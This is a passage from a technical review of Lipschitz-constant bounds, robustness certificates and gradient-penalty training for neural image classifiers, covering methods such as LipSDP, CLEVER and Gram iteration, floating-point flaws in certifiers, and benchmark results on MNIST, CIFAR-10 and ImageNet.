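In the example, the first unit stays on and the second stays off throughout any ball of radius less than 1 around x = 1. The local bound is therefore 3, and the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to the true distance of 1.

The sum runs over pairs of hidden units, and the 1,024 units in the experiments give about a million pairs. The table shows their comparison of global and local certificates for each dataset and regulariser. Each entry is the average ratio of the radius from the product bound to the radius from the local bound. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay penalises the squared weights.

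| Dataset | No regulariser | Dropout | Weight decay | Cross-Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A ratio of 0.13 means the local certificate was nearly eight times as large. On MNIST, the local bound helped most after training with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. This is plausible because the penalty flattens the lead at the training images, and the product of norms does not reflect flatness that exists only near the data.

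Hein and Andriushchenko note that the same technique works in principle for networks with more layers, but the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately, so the amount of computation grows rapidly with depth.

### Tighter bounds for deep networks

Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip method reduces the loss from misalignment. It splits the network at its activation layers and divides the amplification of each inner matrix between the activation layers on either side by taking square roots of the matrix's singular values. It then finds the largest amplification that any on/off pattern allows at each activation layer and multiplies these maxima.

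In an ideal case, every matrix amplifies one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random from layer to layer. Each activation layer then lowers the bound by a factor of π, so the four activation layers between five linear layers lower it by a factor of about 97. The bound fell by less in trained networks. The table shows results for networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search over the input plane comes close to the true constant.

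| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant barely grows up to seven layers, while the product grows ninefold. With ten layers the product is more than 1,100 times the grid-search value, and SeqLip is still 144 times too large. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the figure from 36 million to 5.5 million. (The product differs from that of Szegedy and colleagues because the trained weights were different.)

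The AlexNet figure is also not a guaranteed bound. Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix and searched greedily for the worst pattern. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a search can return a number below the true constant.

Their own method, LipSDP, treats all layers together. When the input of a ReLU changes by Δz, its output changes by some Δh between 0 and Δz, so the product Δh(Δz − Δh) is never negative. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which there are non-negative weights λ_i, one per hidden unit, such that

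L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ_i λ_i Δh_i (Δz_i − Δh_i)

for every input change Δx and all values of the Δh_i, including values that no input can produce. Here Δf is the resulting change in the scores. For a real change the right-hand side is at least zero, so ‖Δf‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. The condition requires a certain matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, which makes the search a semidefinite program, and a solver can find its global optimum.

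In the example, the weights 2 and 18 give L = 6, and no other weights give a smaller value. LipSDP removes all the loss from misalignment, but it constrains each unit separately, so it does not account for the two units never being on together.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with an additional weight for every pair of neurons, but it is not valid. They report that with all these weights the bound almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the constant. However, this version assumes that when the gap between the inputs of two units changes, the gap between their outputs changes by 0 to 1 times as much. The score ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is a counterexample. The gap between the two inputs is always 1, so under the assumption the score could never change, and the program would certify a Lipschitz constant as close to zero as one likes. But the score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes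 from 0 to 1. The form in the review by Luo and colleagues has one weight per neuron and avoids this error.

Even that form is hard to apply to large networks, because its matrix has a row for every input, hidden neuron and output. Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on random networks and on classifiers for MNIST and Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that only neighbouring layers interact in the matrix to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This gives the same bound with less computation, and the saving grows with depth. Other researchers have rewritten the problem for faster, iterative solvers. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP generally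 still scale much worse than the product of norms.

Luo and colleagues describe two further methods that take account of which neurons can be on for a given set of inputs. Fast-Lip (2018) computes a lower and an upper limit for the input of every neuron over a ball. Some neurons are always on in the ball, some are always off, and the rest are undecided. Fast-Lip then bounds each coordinate of the gradient. Suppose the neurons that are always on contribute 2 to a coordinate, and two undecided neurons could add 1.5 and −0.5. The coordinate lies between 1.5 and 3.5, so its absolute value is at most 3.5. The dual norm of the vector of these limits on the absolute values is a valid local Lipschitz constant. It is loose when many neurons are undecided, because Fast-Lip uses the worst on/off pattern for each coordinate separately, and there may be no single input that produces all these patterns.

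LipMIP (2020) avoids this looseness by treating the state of each undecided neuron as an integer variable and searching over inputs and states together. It finds the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded set of inputs when changes are measured in the 1-norm or the infinity-norm, except in cases such as the example above, where both units switch at the same point. The number of possible patterns doubles with every undecided neuron, so exact computation is practical only for small networks.

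Luo and colleagues conclude that with all these methods, tighter bounds take more computation, and that none gives a tight bound for large networks with little computation. Only the product of norms can be computed for the largest networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, cites recent work that applies Lipschitz certificates to models with billions of parameters. Brau and colleagues call the product overly pessimistic for networks with ordinary training. They add that a better estimate alone is not enough, because such training does not push the boundary away from the inputs.

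### Estimates that are not bounds

CLEVER, a 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, can handle large networks because it estimates the local Lipschitz constant without guaranteeing a bound. It draws batches of random points in a ball around the input, computes the dual norm of the lead's gradient at each point, and records the largest value in each batch. These values cannot exceed the true maximum and usually fall short of it, so CLEVER extrapolates from them. According to extreme-value theory, the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distributions. CLEVER fits the reverse Weibull, the family with a finite upper end, to the recorded maxima, takes that upper end as the local Lipschitz constant, and divides the margin by it.

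The fit cannot detect a steep region that no sample has hit. Suppose an input has one coordinate and a score of 1, and the slope is 0.1 almost everywhere within distance 1 of it. The exception is a strip of width 0.001, 0.3 away from the input, where the score drops by 2. A random point within distance 1 hits the strip with a probability of 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 random points all miss it with a probability of 61%. From those samples, the boundary would seem to be more than 1 away, although it is only 0.3 away.

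Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in 2018, arguing that an estimate of a lower bound is not a lower bound, and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overstate the distance, just as it makes gradient-based attacks fail. Weng and colleagues responded by extending CLEVER to networks that process their inputs with a non-differentiable step. The extension replaces that step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. This helps when the evaluator knows where the masking comes from, but the result is still an estimate. Luo and colleagues judge that CLEVER is scalable and often close to the local constant in practice, but provides no formal certificate.

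### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Even the product of the layers' norms is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if no layer's norm is underestimated. The standard way to compute the spectral norm of a weight matrix W is *power iteration*. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the length of Wv for the current unit vector v. W can't stretch any unit vector by more than ‖W‖, so the estimate approaches the norm from below, and Luo and colleagues are wrong to call it an upper-bound estimate.

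Power iteration converges slowly if the two largest singular values are close. *Gram iteration* approaches the norm from above instead. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the spectral norm, so Gram iteration does this n times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then takes the square root n times. This still gives an upper bound, which tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate. The table compares the two methods for a matrix with singular values 2 and 1.9, where power iteration starts halfway between the two directions.

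| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.951 | 2.759 |
| 1 | 1.956 | 2.321 |
| 3 | 1.966 | 2.046 |
| 5 | 1.974 | 2.001 |

After one step, the power iteration estimate is only 2.2% too low. But if ten layers have this matrix, the product of the estimates is 819 instead of 1,024, and every certified radius is 25% too large. Gram iteration converges in fewer steps, but each step multiplies two matrices, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector.

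The Frobenius norm alone would give a valid upper bound, but one too loose to be useful. On Murray's networks, simple formulas of this kind overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product of the layer norms by a factor of ten thousand to ten billion.

In 2025 Tobler and colleagues built a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They reported that earlier certifiers with unverified code could be exploited to issue false certificates, and criticised power iteration because it does not guarantee a valid bound. Their certifier uses Gram iteration with exact fractions, so its arithmetic involves no uncontrolled rounding, but the computation took tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the matrix products in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven limit on the rounding error to the result. This reduces the time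 for the CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds, and the bounds for each layer agree with the exact-fraction ones to within a few parts in 100 billion.

### Rounding in the network itself

Tobler and colleagues' proof assumes that the network also computes with exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, usually about seven. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are, so a real network has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense.

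Murray tested the verified certifier's networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, looking for pairs of inputs that violate its guarantees. In each pair, the certifier guaranteed the first input at some radius, but the running network gave a different class to the second input within that radius. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each network, all at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no pair. The certificates held there because the rounding errors were tiny, but the certifier had not checked their size.

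An attacker who controls the weights can make these errors large. Murray added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and added constants never affect the Lipschitz bound. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes much of the detail the scores depend on. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certified images). The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

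A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this problem, because the rounding error does not shrink with the distance between the inputs. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and certifies an input at radius ε only if, for every rival class,

computed lead − Lε > E₁ + E₂.

E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the lead at the input, and E₂ is an upper bound on that error at every point within ε of the input. The method calculates both by tracking the error from layer to layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the number format.

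The new certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it. The table shows how much the extra safety reduces certified robust accuracy. The results in the last column also use measurements from running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which allow tighter limits on the error. HIGGS is a dataset of particle collisions, and EMNIST-Balanced contains handwritten letters and digits.

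| Dataset and radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Covering rounding | Covering rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST-Balanced, 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

These networks were all trained to keep the Lipschitz bound small, and the results apply to 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing, because its bounds on the rounding error become too large.

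The loss on CIFAR-10 is heavy because each image has 3,072 input values and a Euclidean length about 207 times the certified radius. Longer input vectors produce larger rounding errors, and a smaller radius leaves less room for them in the certificate. The size of the network does not explain the loss, since a network with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point on another version of EMNIST, which has 62 classes and a length-to-radius ratio of 35.

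Assuming exact arithmetic, the certifier guarantees the prediction for 46.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and attacks change it for at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided even without rounding errors, which Murray takes as a sign that the global Lipschitz bound is loose for this network.

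## What does a gradient penalty do to a deep network?

The gradient of a kernel machine's score is linear in the weights, but in a deep network it is a product of the weights of all the layers, and training with a penalty means differentiating this product again. For years the extra computation largely confined gradient penalties to small networks and small images. They now come within a few percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when robustness is measured by attacks rather than certificates.

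### Differentiating through a gradient

Neural networks learn by *backpropagation*. A forward pass computes the loss for a training input, and a backward pass applies the chain rule through the layers to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Extending the backward pass to the input gives the gradient that the penalty needs. This gradient depends on the weights, so training also requires the derivative of the gradient's size with respect to each weight. *Double backpropagation*, which Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced in the early 1990s, computes these derivatives by treating both passes as one long computation and running backpropagation through all of it. They wanted networks to do better on new data, and researchers began using the method to defend against attacks much later.

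For example, suppose a network with a single weight w = 1 and score wx is trained with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−wx)) on the input x = 1 from the positive class. The first backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to x, which is −0.269, so the penalty, its square, is 0.072. The second computes the derivative of the penalty with respect to w, which is 0.039. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is −0.269. With a penalty strength of 1, the total derivative is −0.230, so training still increases w, but more slowly than without the penalty.

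In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count five passes through the network per batch for training with a penalty on the loss gradient, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack. On their hardware, a batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training.

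Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation by measuring the slope with a small step. Let ℓ(x) be the loss at input x and d the unit vector in the direction of its gradient. Then

squared gradient norm ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²,

where h is the length of the step, 0.01 in their experiments. One ordinary backward pass finds d, which the method then treats as a constant, and a second one differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. For infinity-norm attacks, every entry of d has the same size and the sign of the matching entry of the gradient.

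The approximation error can be useful. If the slope is 1 at the input and rises by 10 per unit of distance, the average slope over a step of 0.1 is 1.5. The penalty therefore also discourages slopes that increase just beyond the training input, an increase that does not affect the exact gradient at that input.

### Three things to penalise

Researchers have penalised the gradient of the loss, the gradients of all the class scores, and the differences between the score gradients. The matrix of score gradients, with one row per class, is the *Jacobian*.

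The loss gradient is the cheapest to compute because the loss is a single number. It controls how fast the loss rises as the input moves away from a training point. For the cross-entropy, it equals

−Σ p_k × (gradient of the true class's lead over class k),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k and p_k is the probability the network gives to class k. (The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores.) The loss gradient therefore mostly reflects the slopes towards wrong classes that the network considers likely, and it almost vanishes when the network is confident.

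A penalty on the Jacobian limits how fast each score changes, including changes shared by all scores, which do not affect the decision. The cross-Lipschitz regulariser of Hein and Andriushchenko penalises differences between score gradients, so it limits how fast one class's lead over another changes, which determines the certified radius. It equals 2/K times the squared norm of the Jacobian after the average gradient is subtracted from every row, where K is the number of classes. Computing either penalty directly takes K gradients instead of one.

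Suppose a network has three linear scores, with gradients (5, 0) for class A, (4, 0) for B and (5, 3) for C. At some input of class A, it gives the three classes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A's score then leads B's by 2.30 and C's by 4.50, and the input is at distance 2.3 from class B and 1.5 from class C. The table shows how two changes that don't move the decision boundary affect the three squared penalties.

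| Change to the scores | Loss gradient | Jacobian | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Subtract 5 times the first coordinate from every score | 0.009 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Triple every score | 0.000009 | 675 | 40 |

Training can lower the Jacobian penalty by removing the shared slope, and the loss-gradient penalty by making the network more confident, but neither change increases the distance to the decision boundary. The loss gradient is (−0.09, 0.03), so B contributes three times as much to it as C, although the boundary with C is nearer. Only the penalty on differences weights all pairs of classes equally, including the pair B and C, which is irrelevant to this decision.

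A gradient penalty also has to combine the gradient norms at the training inputs into a single number. *Lipschitz regularization* in the strict sense penalises their maximum. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) uses the maximum to prove that networks do well on new data, but uses the average to defend against adversarial attacks. Most of the experiments below also use an average, which can be small even if the gradient is steep at a few inputs.

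### The 2017 network experiments

Hein and Andriushchenko first tested their penalty on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, for which they could also compute certificates. They compared it with weight decay and dropout in three settings: training on ordinary images, training on randomly altered images (such as rotated and cropped ones), and adversarial training.

On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radius and the size of the change an attack needed to succeed, with similar or lower test error. For one handwritten 1, the attack needed a change of Euclidean length 1.2 with weight decay, 1.1 with dropout and 2.6 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty. With the penalty, the changed image looked like something between a 1 and an 8, but for several other digits it still clearly showed the original digit.

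On CIFAR-10 with altered training images, the penalty did well on test error and on the size of attack needed to change the network's prediction, but the certified radii were not significantly larger. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that a network with one hidden layer is too inaccurate on this dataset for the penalty to help. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, attacks had to be larger with the penalty than with weight decay. Dropout matched the penalty on attack size and had a much lower test error, but its certified radii were slightly worse.

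They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. (A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output.) Successful attacks had to be two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, and the test error rose slightly. Training took ten times as long, probably largely because computing the penalty requires the gradients of all ten scores. They had no certificates for networks this deep, and the factor of two to three may overstate the gain, because their linearising attack can miss a nearby boundary if the penalty flattens the scores only at the image.

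### Transferred attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared Euclidean norm of the loss gradient. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (letters in different typefaces). Most of their accuracy tests used the *fast gradient sign method*, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. This attack takes a single step, so it is weak by current standards.

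The penalised networks were the best at resisting large changes computed for other networks. For changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the size used in adversarial training, the adversarially trained networks were sometimes slightly better. But the penalised networks were vulnerable to changes computed from their own gradients, and those changes fooled all the other networks too. Resistance to changes computed for other networks is therefore poor evidence that the decision boundary is far away, since a change designed for one network may point in a harmless direction for another.

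Combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN, both against attacks on the network itself and against attacks transferred from ordinary networks. Even this combination failed against attacks transferred from a penalised network.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found better evidence in how the changed images looked. When an attack kept altering images of zeros and ones until a penalised network classified them as a chosen digit, many of the results resembled that digit. They also report a small study in which the mistakes of penalised networks seemed more legitimate to people. This agrees with the MNIST example of Hein and Andriushchenko, and suggests that the penalty moved the boundary at least for some simple images.

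### Why larger images need a stronger penalty

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argue that the initial gradients of standard networks make them more vulnerable as images get larger. Engineers usually give a neuron with d inputs random initial weights with a typical size of about 1/√d, so that its output stays in the same range whatever d is. If each of d pixels can change by ε, the output can change by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

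The choice of norm does not affect this growth. The Euclidean norm of the weights does not depend on d, but a change of ε in every pixel has Euclidean length ε√d.

This corrects the earlier estimate by Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth in proportion to the input dimension d. If the average size of the weights stays fixed, increasing the number of inputs from 784 to 150,528 reduces the distance to a linear score's decision boundary from 0.13 to 0.0007. If the weights also shrink by a factor of √192, the distance falls only to 0.009.

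Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d growth for a wide class of ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of how the layers are connected. The proof does not cover trained networks. In their experiments, the growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they strengthened the regularisation. They attribute the growth to the networks rather than the data, since a higher-resolution image should be easier to classify.

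They also found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy, but greatly increased the gradients and the vulnerability. They found that gradient norms differed sharply between training and test images, and suggest that away from the training data, networks may return to gradients like those at the start of training. A penalty applied at training images may therefore be less effective at new ones.

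### One norm between two bounds

A gradient penalty and a limit on the layers' spectral norms both aim at a small Lipschitz constant, but from opposite sides. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, relate both to the RKHS norm. They build on a kernel whose RKHS contains convolutional networks with a smooth approximation of the ReLU and no added constants. The feature map of this kernel never increases distances, so the RKHS norm of a network's score f is a valid Lipschitz constant for it. No one can compute this norm for a realistic network, but it has bounds on both sides:

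steepest gradient of f ≤ RKHS norm of f ≤ a function of the layers' spectral norms.

The left-hand inequality holds because the steepest gradient is the smallest valid Lipschitz constant. The function on the right increases with each spectral norm.

The gradient penalty is based on a lower bound on the norm, so making it small does not guarantee a small norm. In practice the penalty uses only the steepest gradient in the current batch of images, which lowers the bound further. A small upper bound would guarantee a small norm, but the upper bound can be much larger than the norm itself. Bietti and colleagues therefore tried using both bounds, by adding a penalty to the loss and capping the singular values.

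The table shows results on small datasets when the inputs are not attacked. The two middle columns give test accuracy after training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and randomly altered copies of them. The last column gives performance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at recognising families of related proteins from 100 sequences per task. The *perturbation penalty* replaces the gradient with the largest rise in a score that an attack of fixed size can cause.

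| Method | VGG-11 network | ResNet-18 network | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3% | 44.9% | 0.432 |
| Spectral limit | 54.1% | 47.1% | 0.583 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 55.2% | 49.3% | 0.551 |
| Loss-gradient penalty and spectral limit | 55.3% | 48.7% | 0.581 |
| Score-gradient penalty | 54.8% | 49.0% | 0.566 |
| Score-gradient penalty and spectral limit | 55.2% | 49.1% | 0.576 |
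| Perturbation penalty | 51.4% | 48.7% | 0.577 |
| Perturbation penalty and spectral limit | 54.0% | 48.1% | 0.631 |

Both kinds of regularisation clearly beat weight decay. Adding the spectral limit to a gradient penalty changed the CIFAR-10 accuracy by less than one point, and in one case lowered it. On the protein data, the perturbation penalty was the only one that worked better combined with the spectral limit than either method did alone. Bietti and colleagues suggest that gradients are less informative for proteins because the inputs are discrete codes for amino acids, with no valid inputs in between.

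To test robustness, they trained VGG-11 on all of CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent in the Euclidean norm. Limiting the spectral norms alone did not make the network robust, but adding this limit to adversarial training helped. Penalties on the loss gradient kept more accuracy than adversarial training under small attacks. Under larger attacks, the linear approximation behind the penalty became inaccurate and adversarial training did better.

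Stronger adversarial training reduced the lower bound but increased the upper bound, the product of the spectral norms. The network became more stable near the data, but a certificate based on the product would have become weaker relative to the margin. The two bounds stayed closer together with penalties on the score gradients or on perturbations.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman used finite differences to train ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with projected gradient descent and three other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for infinity-norm attacks, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the squared 1-norm of the loss gradient.

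| Training | Error, no attack | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 70.4% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman say adversarial training has an advantage of about five percentage points over the penalty. For attacks of size 8/255, the network trained against attacks of that size has an advantage of nearly 13 points, though it also made many more errors on unattacked images. In the Euclidean norm, the most strongly penalised network required the largest changes to images before it misclassified them, 0.81 on average compared with 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. This comparison gives the penalty an advantage, because the adversarial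 training used infinity-norm attacks.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised the average Euclidean length of a successful attack from 0.55 to 1.75. The top-5 error on unattacked images, meaning the share whose true class was not among the five highest scores, rose from 6.9% to 10.3%. Training on four graphics processors took 34 hours instead of 20. Under attacks with an infinity-norm radius of 8/255, the top-5 error was still 96%, so the network was robust only to small changes.

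They also estimated lower bounds on the boundary distance, using the gradient at the image and an estimate of how far the scores depart from a straight line. These estimates are not certificates, and attacks can exceed the error they predict. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 1, the estimated error at 8/255 was at most 55.3%, but the attacks reached 58.7%. Averaging the network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image, a method called *randomised smoothing*, does give a certificate. For the CIFAR-10 network with the strongest Euclidean penalty, the certified robust accuracy was 37% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best network from earlier work that used this method. Both figures apply to the averaged classifier, not to the network itself.

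### Smooth activations

The strongest results for a plain gradient penalty come from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient in a Swin Transformer, a modern image network that uses a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. They computed the penalty exactly, with double backpropagation, and never trained on attacked images. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with infinity-norm changes to the images.

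| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial, three steps | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 and took 63% of the time per batch. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack to 52.5% but lowered accuracy without attack by about 1.5 percentage points.

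To find out why earlier penalties had done worse, they replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with a smooth function, either GeLU or SiLU, and trained each version with the same settings.

| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, 4/255 | Adversarial, no attack | Adversarial, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

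Smooth activations improved the results of adversarial training by one or two points and those of the gradient penalty by more than 23. The gradient of a ReLU network depends on which units are on, and it jumps when a unit switches on or off. Double backpropagation differentiates the penalty as if the on/off pattern were fixed, so the derivative leaves out how weight changes affect the penalty by switching units. With a smooth activation, units turn on gradually and the derivative includes this effect.

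Finlay and Oberman obtained useful robustness with the ReLU, so it does not always prevent a gradient penalty from working. It may have helped that their step has finite length and so can cross kinks that an exact gradient misses. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that, even with smooth activations, training collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or if the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. They suggest that these problems may also have held back earlier work.

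These results were tested more thoroughly than those in most earlier work on gradient penalties. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and others that aim at particular wrong classes. Doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding two more attacks raised it by 0.08. Changes transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than those computed on the penalised network itself, as expected when gradients are informative. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted change grew. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the results, although a better attack could still lower the figures.

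On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a gradient penalty classified 39.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack at radius 8/255, compared with 42.1% for an adversarially trained network. The penalised network was eight points more accurate on unattacked images, but the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, with only 69.8% accuracy on those images. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network had reached 83.7% without attack and 54% under attack at the same radius, though they used a different network and weaker attacks.

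Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that penalising the 1-norm of the loss gradient is equivalent, to first order, to training on images changed by the fast gradient sign method. On ImageNet, however, training with this one-step attack eventually collapsed, while training with the penalty did not. At one point the network trained with the attack classified 52% of images correctly under that attack, but less than 10% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent.

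The remaining gap to full adversarial training seems to come from behaviour away from the training images. The loss gradient had an average Euclidean norm of 0.31 in both networks on unattacked images, but it grew faster in the penalised network along the path of an attack. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues briefly trained the adversarially trained network with the penalty at attacked images, its accuracy rose slightly, to 56.5%. One could also penalise the growth of the gradient directly, but this requires second derivatives with respect to the input. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put the time for such training at about four times that of ordinary training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, which studies the stability of explanations rather than decisions.

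### Penalties on direction

A network can also become more robust if its gradients point in harmless directions, even when nothing limits their length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges of objects in the image. They trained a network to align its score gradients with these edges, without penalising the norm. It classified 35.0% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the accuracy that adversarial training achieves.

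In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) align the loss gradient with the input, and in deeper layers with the layer's features. If the gradient is parallel to the image, only changes that brighten or darken the whole pattern affect the loss to first order, and they argue that such changes are mostly harmless. On CIFAR-10, they report up to 15.2% higher accuracy than adversarial training under attacks using a strong version of projected gradient descent.

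The evidence for this is much weaker than for the ImageNet results. The experiments used a small network and ran the attacks one at a time, although a defence should withstand whichever attack works best on each image. They also tested only images that all the compared networks classified correctly, so the percentages are not robust accuracies on the whole test set. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images. In the version that aligned only the first layer, the average cosine of the angle between gradient and image was 0.94 on training images but 0.47 on test images. At a cosine of 0.47, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image is 88% as long as the whole gradient.

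*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) avoids differentiating with respect to the input. A ReLU sets the negative entries of a vector to zero, which is the same as subtracting the vector's component along its own negative part. The method carries these negative parts back to the input through the weight matrices, which gives one direction per hidden layer. The penalty limits how strongly the network responds to input changes along these few directions, and computing it takes only extra forward passes.

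On MNIST, the directions captured much of what attacks exploit. Removing them from the attacks' changes cut the success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Under AutoAttack, the penalised networks matched three-step adversarial training for changes of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step training for changes of up to 1.2%. They did worse than each for larger changes. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so 2% is about 0.2, roughly a tenth of the average change that fooled the small network of Szegedy and colleagues. Johnson and Rim consider such small changes the original problem, but they do not claim that the method works on larger images.

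## Why can a small gradient at a point hide a nearby boundary?

Engineers use a gradient penalty to push the decision boundary away from the training points, but a network can make the penalty small without moving the boundary. The scores can be flat at the training points and steep just beyond them. Shrinking all the scores together also reduces their gradients but leaves the boundary in place. If the penalty uses the gradient of the loss, it can be small even where the scores are steep, because the loss is almost flat when the network is very confident in the correct class. Small gradients can also make gradient-based attacks fail, so a fragile network may pass the usual tests.

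### Flat at the point, steep beside it

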